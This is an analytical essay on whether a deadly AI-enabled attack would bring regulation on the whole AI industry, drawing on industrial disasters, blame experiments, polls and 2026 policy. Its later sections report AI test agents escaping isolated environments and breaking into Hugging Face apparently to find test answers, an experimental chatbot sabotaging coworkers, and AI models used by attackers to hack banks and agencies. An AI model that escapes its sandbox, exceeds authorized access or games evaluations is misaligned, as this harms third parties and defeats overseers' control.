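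The moratorium's effects also outlasted it. The government lifted it on October 12, 2010, but issued no deepwater permit until February 28, 2011. In the eleven months after the explosion, regulators approved 39 wells in deep and shallow water, or about 3.5 a month, compared with more than seven a month before it. Seahawk Drilling, which worked in shallow water and so was outside the original ban, filed for bankruptcy in February 2011 and blamed the slow permits.

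Even so, the damage was smaller than many people had predicted. Only two of the deepwater rigs that the ban affected left the Gulf, and many companies used the time to repair and upgrade their equipment. *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* found that employment in Louisiana's coastal parishes rose, despite forecasts of major job losses. An AI developer might similarly be able to move staff to other work during a short halt.

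### The Tylenol poisonings

In 1982 somebody put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, killing seven people in the Chicago area. That fall the US Food and Drug Administration required tamper-resistant packaging for most nonprescription drugs. Of the cases here, this one most resembles the misuse of AI, because a criminal used an ordinary product as a weapon and the government responded with a rule for the whole industry.

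Barnett and King cite a 1989 study by Mitchell that put the loss to makers of over-the-counter drugs at $4.06 billion. Johnson & Johnson's competitors could have gained customers who no longer trusted Tylenol, but their own capsules were just as easy to tamper with, and they had to change their packaging too. Patten and Nance, in *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment*, cite a 1992 study of the case by Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain for the view that the prospect of regulation reduces the value of other firms in an industry.

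Part of the loss may have come from fear of copycat poisonings or from falling demand for capsules, though an industry total can't show how much. Still, drug companies lost money even though the poisoner was plainly responsible for the deaths, which weakens the objection that people will blame the criminal and leave the industry alone.

However, a company could comply simply by adding a seal that customers could see. AI safeguards are much less visible, so an AI-enabled attack might do more lasting harm to the industry.

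### When competitors gain

When a company loses customers, its competitors may gain them. In July 2020 Intel announced a long delay in its next generation of chips. Johannesson and colleagues write that Intel's shares fell sharply while those of its competitor AMD jumped, because investors expected AMD to benefit. The delay was specific to Intel and gave no one a reason to regulate chips.

Competitors can also gain if a disaster makes their product scarcer or more expensive. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, gasoline prices rose. Patten and Nance studied 25 other oil companies over the next fifteen trading days and concluded that investors had treated the higher prices as good news. The prospect of stricter regulation may also have hurt these companies, but an event study measures only the combined effect of the higher prices and the expected regulation.

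Customers may instead abandon the whole technology, and then the makers of substitutes gain. Ferstl and colleagues found that in the week after Fukushima, German solar companies had an average abnormal return of about 53 percent, while German nuclear utilities lost about 6 percent. AI has fewer ready substitutes, so customers who left one developer would probably go to another.

A firm can lose value when a competitor's product fails, even if it sells a similar product that customers could buy instead. Barnett and King cite a 1985 finding by Jarrell and Peltzman that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. Investors may have thought that General Motors cars had similar defects or that the company would face the same new demands from regulators.

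An AI developer could gain or lose from an attack that used a competitor's model, depending on how much the attack raised the probability of a backlash. Suppose the developer would win customers worth $10 billion, while a backlash would cost it $100 billion. If the attack raised the probability of a backlash by 5 percentage points, the developer would gain $5 billion on average. If the attack raised it by 30 points, the developer would lose $20 billion on average. The developer would break even at 10 points, and below that it would have no financial reason to help its competitor prevent the attack.

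### Failures of AI products

The evidence on AI is much more limited. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at publicly traded companies. It found that the failures reduced the companies' value, and that losses were larger for small firms and for more recent failures. Failures of accuracy caused the largest losses, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

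This suggests that investors take AI failures seriously and may be becoming less forgiving. But Song and colleagues measured the loss only to the company whose service failed, so their result doesn't show what other AI companies would lose. That loss may also come from unhappy customers or expected lawsuits as well as from regulation. Investors' reaction to an inaccurate chatbot is also a poor guide to how they would react to a misuse catastrophe, in which the model might work exactly as the attacker wished.

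News about one AI developer can affect other companies' share prices. In February 2026 Anthropic released a tool for legal work, and shares of Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. Johannesson and colleagues said the falls were consistent with investors expecting tougher competition for publishers and legal software companies. These companies lost value because an AI product seemed likely to succeed, so their losses are weak evidence of what a failure would do. But they show that researchers could study the effects of an attack even if the developer of the AI involved had no publicly traded shares, by looking at the share prices of its suppliers, customers and competitors.

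## Experiments and polls on whether people blame one AI company or all

Investors who sell one AI developer's shares after another developer's failure are guessing how the public will react. Researchers have tested part of that reaction by describing an AI failure to people and asking what they think of other AI systems. Polls on how strictly the government should regulate AI suggest that most Americans want rules for the whole industry before a disaster happens.

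### Generalizing from one AI system to others

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants in total. In the first, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care had dropped from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky was to make similar mistakes, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

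Nationally representative participants and people who worked or had trained in technology showed the same pattern. In the main experiments, the gap was about 0.3 to 0.65 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small to medium. A randomly chosen participant who had read about an algorithm would be more pessimistic than a randomly chosen participant from the other group roughly six or seven times out of ten.

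This is probably because people think algorithms are more alike than humans are. In one experiment, some participants also read that states used different contractors and that the resulting algorithms had very little in common. This lowered the average rating from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not significantly higher than the rating for a person.

Every participant read about a failure, so the experiments do not show how much a failure changed anyone's opinion of other algorithms. Participants may already have distrusted algorithms. The result about contractors counts against this explanation, because a general distrust should have persisted despite the extra information. But that information made the expected answer almost obvious.

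*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included the missing comparison. In its first experiment, with 720 participants, some people read about an office chatbot that deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Others read about a chatbot that downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely chatbots in general were to do various immoral things, on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 3.93 after the sabotage and 2.74 without it. When the assistant in the story was human, the average rating for human assistants in general was 3.49 after the sabotage and 2.67 without it. The two increases did not differ significantly.

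The second experiment, with 684 participants, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about AIs or humans in general. Ezal's sabotage raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 when participants believed Ezal was an AI. When they believed Ezal was human, the rating for humans rose only from 4.05 to 4.15. The assistant's behavior explained about 13 percent of the variation in ratings of the group in the first experiment and 6 percent in the second, after setting aside other factors.

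Manoli and colleagues concluded that people judge AIs as a group more harshly than humans as a group for one member's misconduct. Yet even after the sabotage in the study, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave badly. Participants knew much less about AIs than about humans, so it was reasonable for them to learn more from a single case of AI misconduct.

If that is the explanation, the effect could shrink as people gain experience with AI. Longoni and colleagues published their results online shortly before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. By the summer of 2026, about four in five Americans had used AI in the past month, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People who use several companies' models may have learned to tell them apart. But participants who did well on a quiz about AI generalized from failures as much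 as those who did badly, though the quiz did not measure everyday experience.

### When a company should distance itself from a rival

An AI developer's competitors would probably prefer the public to blame that developer rather than the technology. In another experiment by Longoni and colleagues, 299 participants read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated benefits. They rated the chance that another algorithm would fail at 5.14, compared with 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. A headline that names the company may therefore harm its competitors less than one that blames AI. But participants mostly assumed that people had made the brand's decisions, and they might not assume this about a company that sells AI.

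In *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, Wang and Laufer (2025) describe two conditions for one company's crisis to spread to others. People must easily connect the companies, for example because they share an industry, a home country or a marketing message, and must see the crisis as a sign of a problem that all such companies have. Wang and Laufer think five kinds of AI crisis are especially likely to spread: deceptive content, job losses, technical failures, leaks of private data, and discrimination. They don't list deliberate attacks, but one that used a developer's model could easily meet both conditions, since the leading developers sell similar products and all struggle to prevent misuse.

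They advise a company to distance itself from a rival when both conditions hold and news coverage or social media shows that the crisis is spreading. An earlier denial could suggest a connection that nobody had made. The company should then explain how its technology, safety measures and human oversight differ, and support this with technical documents or outside endorsements. The simplest case is a company with no connection to the product. After a 2020 data breach at Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, Bank of America announced that it had never been a client.

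Wang and Laufer illustrate their advice with cases where a crisis seems to have spread. They did not test how often crises stay contained or how well denials work. The experiment about contractors offers some support, but its participants heard from nobody who disagreed. If a developer claimed that its own model would have refused to help the attackers, researchers and journalists would be eager to prove it wrong.

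A developer that hopes to be judged separately from its competitors after an attack has some reason to have better safeguards than theirs, provided outsiders can check them. That hope doesn't give it a reason to help competitors improve, because if they caught up, it could no longer show that its own safeguards were better.

### Why the experiments say little about a catastrophe

A wrong benefit payment or a missed office deadline is far less severe than mass deaths, and severity probably increases blame. Manoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Hong in which 248 people read about road accidents. Participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and assigned more blame when the accident was severe.

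The experiments also lacked an outside attacker. Ezal chose to sabotage its coworkers, whereas in a misuse catastrophe people would have given the AI its orders. In a study by Stuart and Kneer, also cited by Manoli and colleagues, 513 participants read about decisions that put others at risk. When harm resulted, they blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation that had made the same decision. This suggests that people look for a human or a company to hold responsible, but after an attack they could blame the attackers, the developer or both.

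Finally, people's attitudes toward AI systems don't necessarily match their views on regulation. Someone can distrust chatbots and still oppose licensing. The experiment that comes closest to measuring social license had 200 people read about mistakes in a police department's monitoring of child abuse. Their trust in another department that used an algorithm averaged 2.52 out of 7, compared with 4.02 for one that used a person. Longoni and colleagues also found that parents were less willing to apply for family benefits after reading about an algorithm's mistakes than after reading about a person's. However, participants answered right after reading, and a law can take months or years to pass.

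### Support for strict rules before any catastrophe

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, using online panels that people choose to join. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents the results of several forced choices between two policies:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
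| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The standards would require safety measures for the most advanced models, including guardrails to stop people from using them to create biological weapons. The ban would cover systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

The option without regulation made users responsible for any illegal activity, so it resembles the view that society should punish attackers and leave developers alone. Only 8 percent preferred it to mandatory standards. The wording probably raised support for the standards, since few people would object to preventing biological weapons. But support for federal oversight was at least 59 percent in all eight versions of the question.

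Support for a halt depends much more on the alternative offered. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of 2,000 adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for limits on AI and sponsored the survey. Answers to forced-choice questions suggest that many people who favor a pause would accept mandatory standards instead.

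A survey for the University of Pennsylvania found similar demand for regulation. From February 17 to March 20, 2026, it asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65 percent answered "too little," including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. The parties differed by 24 points on this question, compared with 5 points when the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between standards and no regulation. Republicans may have been reluctant to criticize the government's record while their party held the presidency.

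The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28 about the pace of AI development rather than about a law. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Officials who reject a pause because of China may therefore be giving a reason that many voters do not find very important.

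Another poll, for a Harvard research center, found that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026).

### What an attack could still change

With support this high, an attack cannot convert many more people, but it could make supporters care more. Suppose that 78 percent of voters want mandatory standards, but only 5 percent of those voters would choose a candidate based on the issue. A legislator who opposes standards then risks losing about 4 percent of the electorate. If an attack raised support to 85 percent without making anyone care more, the potential loss would still be about 4 percent. If it also led 30 percent of supporters to vote on the issue, the potential loss would be about a quarter of the electorate.

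This may be why broad support has not yet produced stricter federal law, much as majority support for a ban on assault weapons has not led Republican legislatures to pass one. Voters also have no obvious party to turn to. Labow reports that 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue, so voters might come to feel some of the urgency without an attack.

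The polls do not clearly show whether the events of 2026 changed opinion on the pace of AI. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) put the share holding that view at 63 percent in February. That is almost the same as the 64 percent who said "too fast" in late September, after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. But YouGov (2026) reported 71 percent in May, and *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported only half of voters in September. Differences between pollsters and their questions could easily hide a real change.

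The Pennsylvania researchers avoided this problem by questioning mostly the same people again in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little rose only from 65 to 68 percent, which could be chance, while opposition to new data centers in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent. Evidently, general demand for regulation can stay level while opposition to something specific grows quickly. After an attack, people might turn against a particular kind of model or company in the same way.

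All these polls measured opinion before any catastrophe. A questionnaire by the Program for Public Consultation (2025) warned respondents that bad actors might use AI to take down energy grids. Such answers show what people want when they think about a possible attack, but grief and fear might lead them to want harsher measures after a real one.

If the polls are a fair guide, careful developers could face new regulation after an attack even if nobody blamed them for it. Most voters already favor rules for every company that builds the most advanced models, so legislators would need only a reason to hurry. Mandatory standards would probably cost developers much less than a ban on more powerful systems. The outcome could depend on which proposals legislators had ready when the attack came, because the ban won 63 percent support against no regulation but only 21 percent against mandatory standards.

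## What governments have done after AI incidents so far

No misuse catastrophe has happened yet, but AI systems have killed a pedestrian, helped spies and thieves get into computers, and broken into a company's systems without being told to. Officials mostly acted against the company responsible or the human attackers. Governments also adopted rules for every large developer in these years, though work on many of them began before the incident that seemed to prompt them.

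### Two crashes and two suspensions

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and the employee who was supposed to take over in an emergency was not watching the road. Eight days later Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's permission to test in the state. Ducey had courted self-driving companies with light rules, and he took no action against the other companies after the crash.

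Waymo, Google's sister company, said its cars could have handled the situation. It kept driving around Phoenix and opened a paid taxi service there that December. Toyota and Nvidia paused their road tests, and Boston asked two start-ups that had nothing to do with the crash to stop testing until it had reviewed their procedures. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020.

The crash may also have helped block a bill the industry wanted, which would have let companies put many more self-driving cars on American roads. The bill stalled in the Senate that year, but several senators had objected to it before the crash, so it might have failed anyway.

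On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise's competitor Waymo kept its permits, and in March 2024 another state regulator let it expand to Los Angeles.

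Cruise's fines and penalties came to about $2.1 million, including one for filing a false report. General Motors lost far more, having spent over $10 billion on Cruise by the time it gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

In both cases, regulators restricted the company responsible, and its main rival grew. Each crash involved one company's car on a public street, and recordings showed what the car did. California had issued each company a separate permit, so it could take away Cruise's without affecting Waymo's. AI developers have no such permit for a state to suspend. A licensing system would create one and could make punishment after an attack more selective.

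### Attackers who used AI models

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty companies and government agencies. A few attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work.

A committee of the US House of Representatives asked Amodei to testify, and one senator called for making AI regulation a national priority at once. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that the senator was being manipulated by people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence. In December President Trump signed an executive order intended to stop states from regulating AI. He had wanted a single national standard before the espionage campaign was disclosed, so the order was not a response to the disclosure, but the campaign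 evidently did not change his mind.

Attacks on a series of South Korean financial firms in the fall of 2026 exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. Yonhap's *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike suspected an unidentified Chinese speaker. The attacker used models from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Elon Musk's xAI, running them through Claude Code, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*.

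An AI-enabled attack would be hard to attribute to one developer. DeepSeek and Zhipu are Chinese companies that usually publish their models' weights, so South Korea could do little to withdraw the models.

Korean officials focused on the hackers and the banks. Police tried to find out whether one person or an organized group was responsible, and the financial sector's defenses came under intense scrutiny, according to Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*. In response, regulators considered easing the rules that keep banks' internal networks separate from the internet, so that banks could use AI to defend themselves.

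In Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system directed an attacker toward a water utility's control network, but the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described the case to a US Senate subcommittee. He said many smaller American utilities lacked the staff and money to monitor their networks, and he wanted clearer federal help for utilities under attack.

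The Korean attacks are the closest case so far to the kind of attack the backlash argument is about, because a person deliberately misused several companies' AI against important institutions. They suggest that governments may treat such an attack as a problem of crime and weak defenses. But leaked customer records frighten people much less than deaths, and the banks were easy to blame because they had failed to protect the data.

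### The break-in at Hugging Face

The strongest official response followed an incident with no human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of the agents escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Chris Painter of the nonprofit evaluator METR told the Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in.

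Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the test answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Nobody was hurt and no user had asked for the attack, so it was neither a catastrophe nor misuse. The incident still shows how officials respond when they know exactly whose AI was responsible.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. Within two weeks, a House cybersecurity panel had asked for a briefing (Reuters, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI's AI agent security breach*, 2026) and 15 state attorneys general had ordered the company to preserve evidence (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI's failure to make its products safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States" (quoted in City & State PA, 2026).

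In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to both OpenAI and Anthropic with questions, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's own agents had also escaped test environments and hacked other companies, so the letter is not an example of a careful company facing scrutiny because of another company's carelessness.

On September 10 the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, as Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Senators from both parties also sent the company questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, 2026). On September 29 an advocacy group sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. At the subcommittee's hearing the next day, which Altman declined to attend, Hawley argued that developers should have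 to pay for any damage their systems cause.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused the company of misleading the public about its safety practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

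The suit relies on laws not written for AI, which prohibit unfair business practices and public nuisances. It asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement, or each person who relied on one, as a separate violation. But the other remedies California wants are probably the larger threat. They include orders to change how OpenAI works and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

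*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had found. After an attack, competitors will find it harder to distance themselves from the company at fault if they have had similar failures, as Anthropic had.

OpenAI was also unusually easy for California to pursue, because it had signed a binding agreement with Bonta in 2025. The agreement required security commitments in return for approval of OpenAI's restructuring, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico. The same report says that Bonta was watching whether the rest of the industry obeyed state law.

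### Rules that cover every large developer

The main American laws and bills on frontier AI apply to developers above a certain size or models above a certain capability, regardless of the company's record.

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The incidents they must report are mostly those that cause death or injury, which may be why the Hugging Face break-in fell below its reporting threshold. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of any covered company's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

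The federal proposals would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

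| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
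| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Frontier developers | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Developers of advanced models | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, liability |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Anyone developing the banned systems | A ban, and a pause on advanced AI development |

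None of the proposals in the table has passed. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That description fits the Hugging Face break-in very well, but it may not fit a misuse catastrophe, in which the model might do exactly what its user intended.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. That power would let the government respond to an attack without waiting for Congress.

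### What was already under way

The Hugging Face break-in came too late to have caused the state laws. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the month of the break-in, but the state's legislators normally finish their session by the end of May, so they had almost certainly passed the bill before the break-in.

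On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which treated AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order told agencies to design, by August 1, a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model. It also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). The order also states that it gives no authority to create licensing requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes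 AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

Within seven weeks the administration was deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models, according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approved releases. The report appeared four days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

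The administration finished its framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but kept it secret. The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

The closest thing the United States has to AI licensing seems to have come from worry about what new models could do, before any disaster, and it came without a new law. After an attack, an administration could tighten these informal controls in days, and developers would struggle to challenge unpublished requirements.

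The FRONTIER Act's timing can also suggest too strong a link to OpenAI's disclosure. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on July 23, two days after the disclosure, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft AI framework seven weeks earlier.

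### What changed after the break-in

The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill was also meant to spare developers a patchwork of state rules. None of the three main federal proposals in December would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." This setback is similar to the one self-driving companies had in 2018, when the bill they wanted stalled. AI developers are now less likely to get relief from existing burdens, though nobody has imposed new ones on them yet.

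The break-in may have contributed to this shift. Liu reported that it became the hearing's main example of why the danger was no longer hypothetical, and one witness, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, called recent incidents "our warning shots." Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were by then pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

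But Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic caused alarm in the same month. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley's inquiry drew on both the break-in and recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence. Those warnings may explain why the politics changed more in September than in the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

Another possibility is that the revised bill dropped its override of state laws more because of the November elections than because of any incident. Democrats won both houses of Congress, so Trahan had less need for a Republican partner, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI had not decided many races, but strong legislation had become much more likely.

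Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). These worries can explain why legislators wanted to act on AI, but they explain the content of the December proposals less well, because testing models for dangerous abilities doesn't help laid-off workers or towns that don't want a data center. Incidents and warnings about extreme risks probably had more influence on what the bills require.

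The September White House accord looks more like a response to events, but it is also the weakest measure. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan for audits and internal controls that left the industry to regulate itself. OpenAI accepted the same terms as companies that had no part in the break-in.

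In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitments remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a developer would be unlikely to spend billions to avoid a response like this.

The reactions that clearly resulted from the break-in, such as the attorneys general's letter and California's lawsuit, targeted OpenAI. The measures that cover all developers either began earlier or have several possible causes. This is more encouraging for careful developers than the nuclear cases, but the evidence comes from an incident in which the culprit identified itself and investigators could read its agents' messages.

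### From a break-in to a deadly attack

More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed no binding law in response. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By comparison, Congress created the TSA about ten weeks after the September 11 attacks.

That delay is weak evidence of what would follow mass deaths. Suppose someone puts the chance that Congress would pass a strict law after a deadly attack at 50 percent. A Congress that would pass one might still have had an 80 percent chance of passing nothing after a break-in that hurt nobody, compared with 95 percent for a Congress that would not. The lack of a law after the break-in should then lower the estimate only to about 46 percent.

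Smaller incidents are more useful for showing which arguments officials still make afterward. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst still objected that China would not join a pause, and Senator Gary Peters worried about falling behind. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The break-in had not settled the dispute, and officials would probably repeat these arguments after a deadly attack, though with less time to debate them.

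An incident that killed people would also be more likely than the break-in to trigger SB 53's reporting duties, and victims' families could sue for much larger sums than California is seeking in penalties. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged the senators to consider strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, for AI agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

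The attackers' methods would partly determine whether officials still singled out one developer. If the attackers used one company's model and left records, that company could face lawsuits like the one against OpenAI, on a much larger scale. If they combined several models, as the hacker in South Korea reportedly did, prosecutors would struggle to choose a defendant. The bills already before Congress avoid this problem because they cover every frontier developer.

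## What analysts and developers expect after an attack, and how developers prepare

A deadly attack might be enough to get one of these bills through Congress. People who worry about advanced AI call such an event a warning shot because it could persuade people to act against a larger danger, though they disagree about whether it would. AI executives have begun rehearsing for such an attack, and their preparations are some of the most direct evidence of whether fear of a backlash makes them more careful.

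### Whether a disaster would bring restraint

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a LessWrong forum post from around 2022, argued that governments would restrict AI research after an AI disaster. Some pessimists had concluded otherwise because governments have done little to prevent another pandemic, even though COVID-19 killed millions of people. The post's author replied that a pandemic looks like a natural event, whereas an AI disaster would give the public, journalists and politicians a company to blame, as Three Mile Island had. If journalists could pin millions of deaths on one large technology company, the author expected "a near shutdown of AI research," or at least hurdles like those that drug companies face.

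The post describes a hypothetical accident in which a company releases an AI agent that attacks people on its own. After a deliberate attack, the public could blame the attacker as well as the company. The comparison to nuclear power is also weaker than its author assumes, because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island.

In the comments on the post, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, called its title too confident. He thought a disaster could plausibly either slow AI down or speed it up, since it might convince governments that AI was powerful and deserved much more investment. The disaster might also come only weeks before a far worse catastrophe. The strictest rules would probably appear in the countries with the most careful researchers, which would help reckless researchers elsewhere.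 A disaster would also frighten officials without showing them what to do, so they might write bad rules that proved hard to change.

The author agreed that governments would handle the problem badly. Most of Bensinger's objections concern whether the rules would make anyone safer, but a useless rule costs a developer money just as a good one does. The objections therefore do little to weaken the argument that backlash would be costly for developers, except for the possibility that a disaster would bring more investment. Another commenter raised a more serious doubt, expecting strong regulation after a large disaster but not after a small one, and thinking small ones more likely.

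The political scientist John Kingdon argued more generally that a major policy change needs a problem people can't ignore, a workable solution that experts have already prepared, and favorable politics. When all three coincide, they open a "policy window," and somebody has to push a proposal through before it closes.

By this account, an attack in 2027 would be more dangerous to developers than one in 2022, when there were hardly any AI bills to pass. ChatGPT's release late that year alarmed many governments, but it led mainly to testing institutes and non-binding declarations. Legislators now have draft bills to license, audit or halt AI development, most voters favor mandatory standards, and Democrats will control Congress from January. An attack could make passing those bills urgent. Politics is the weakest part of this argument, because President Trump would still have to sign a bill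 or Congress would have to override his veto.

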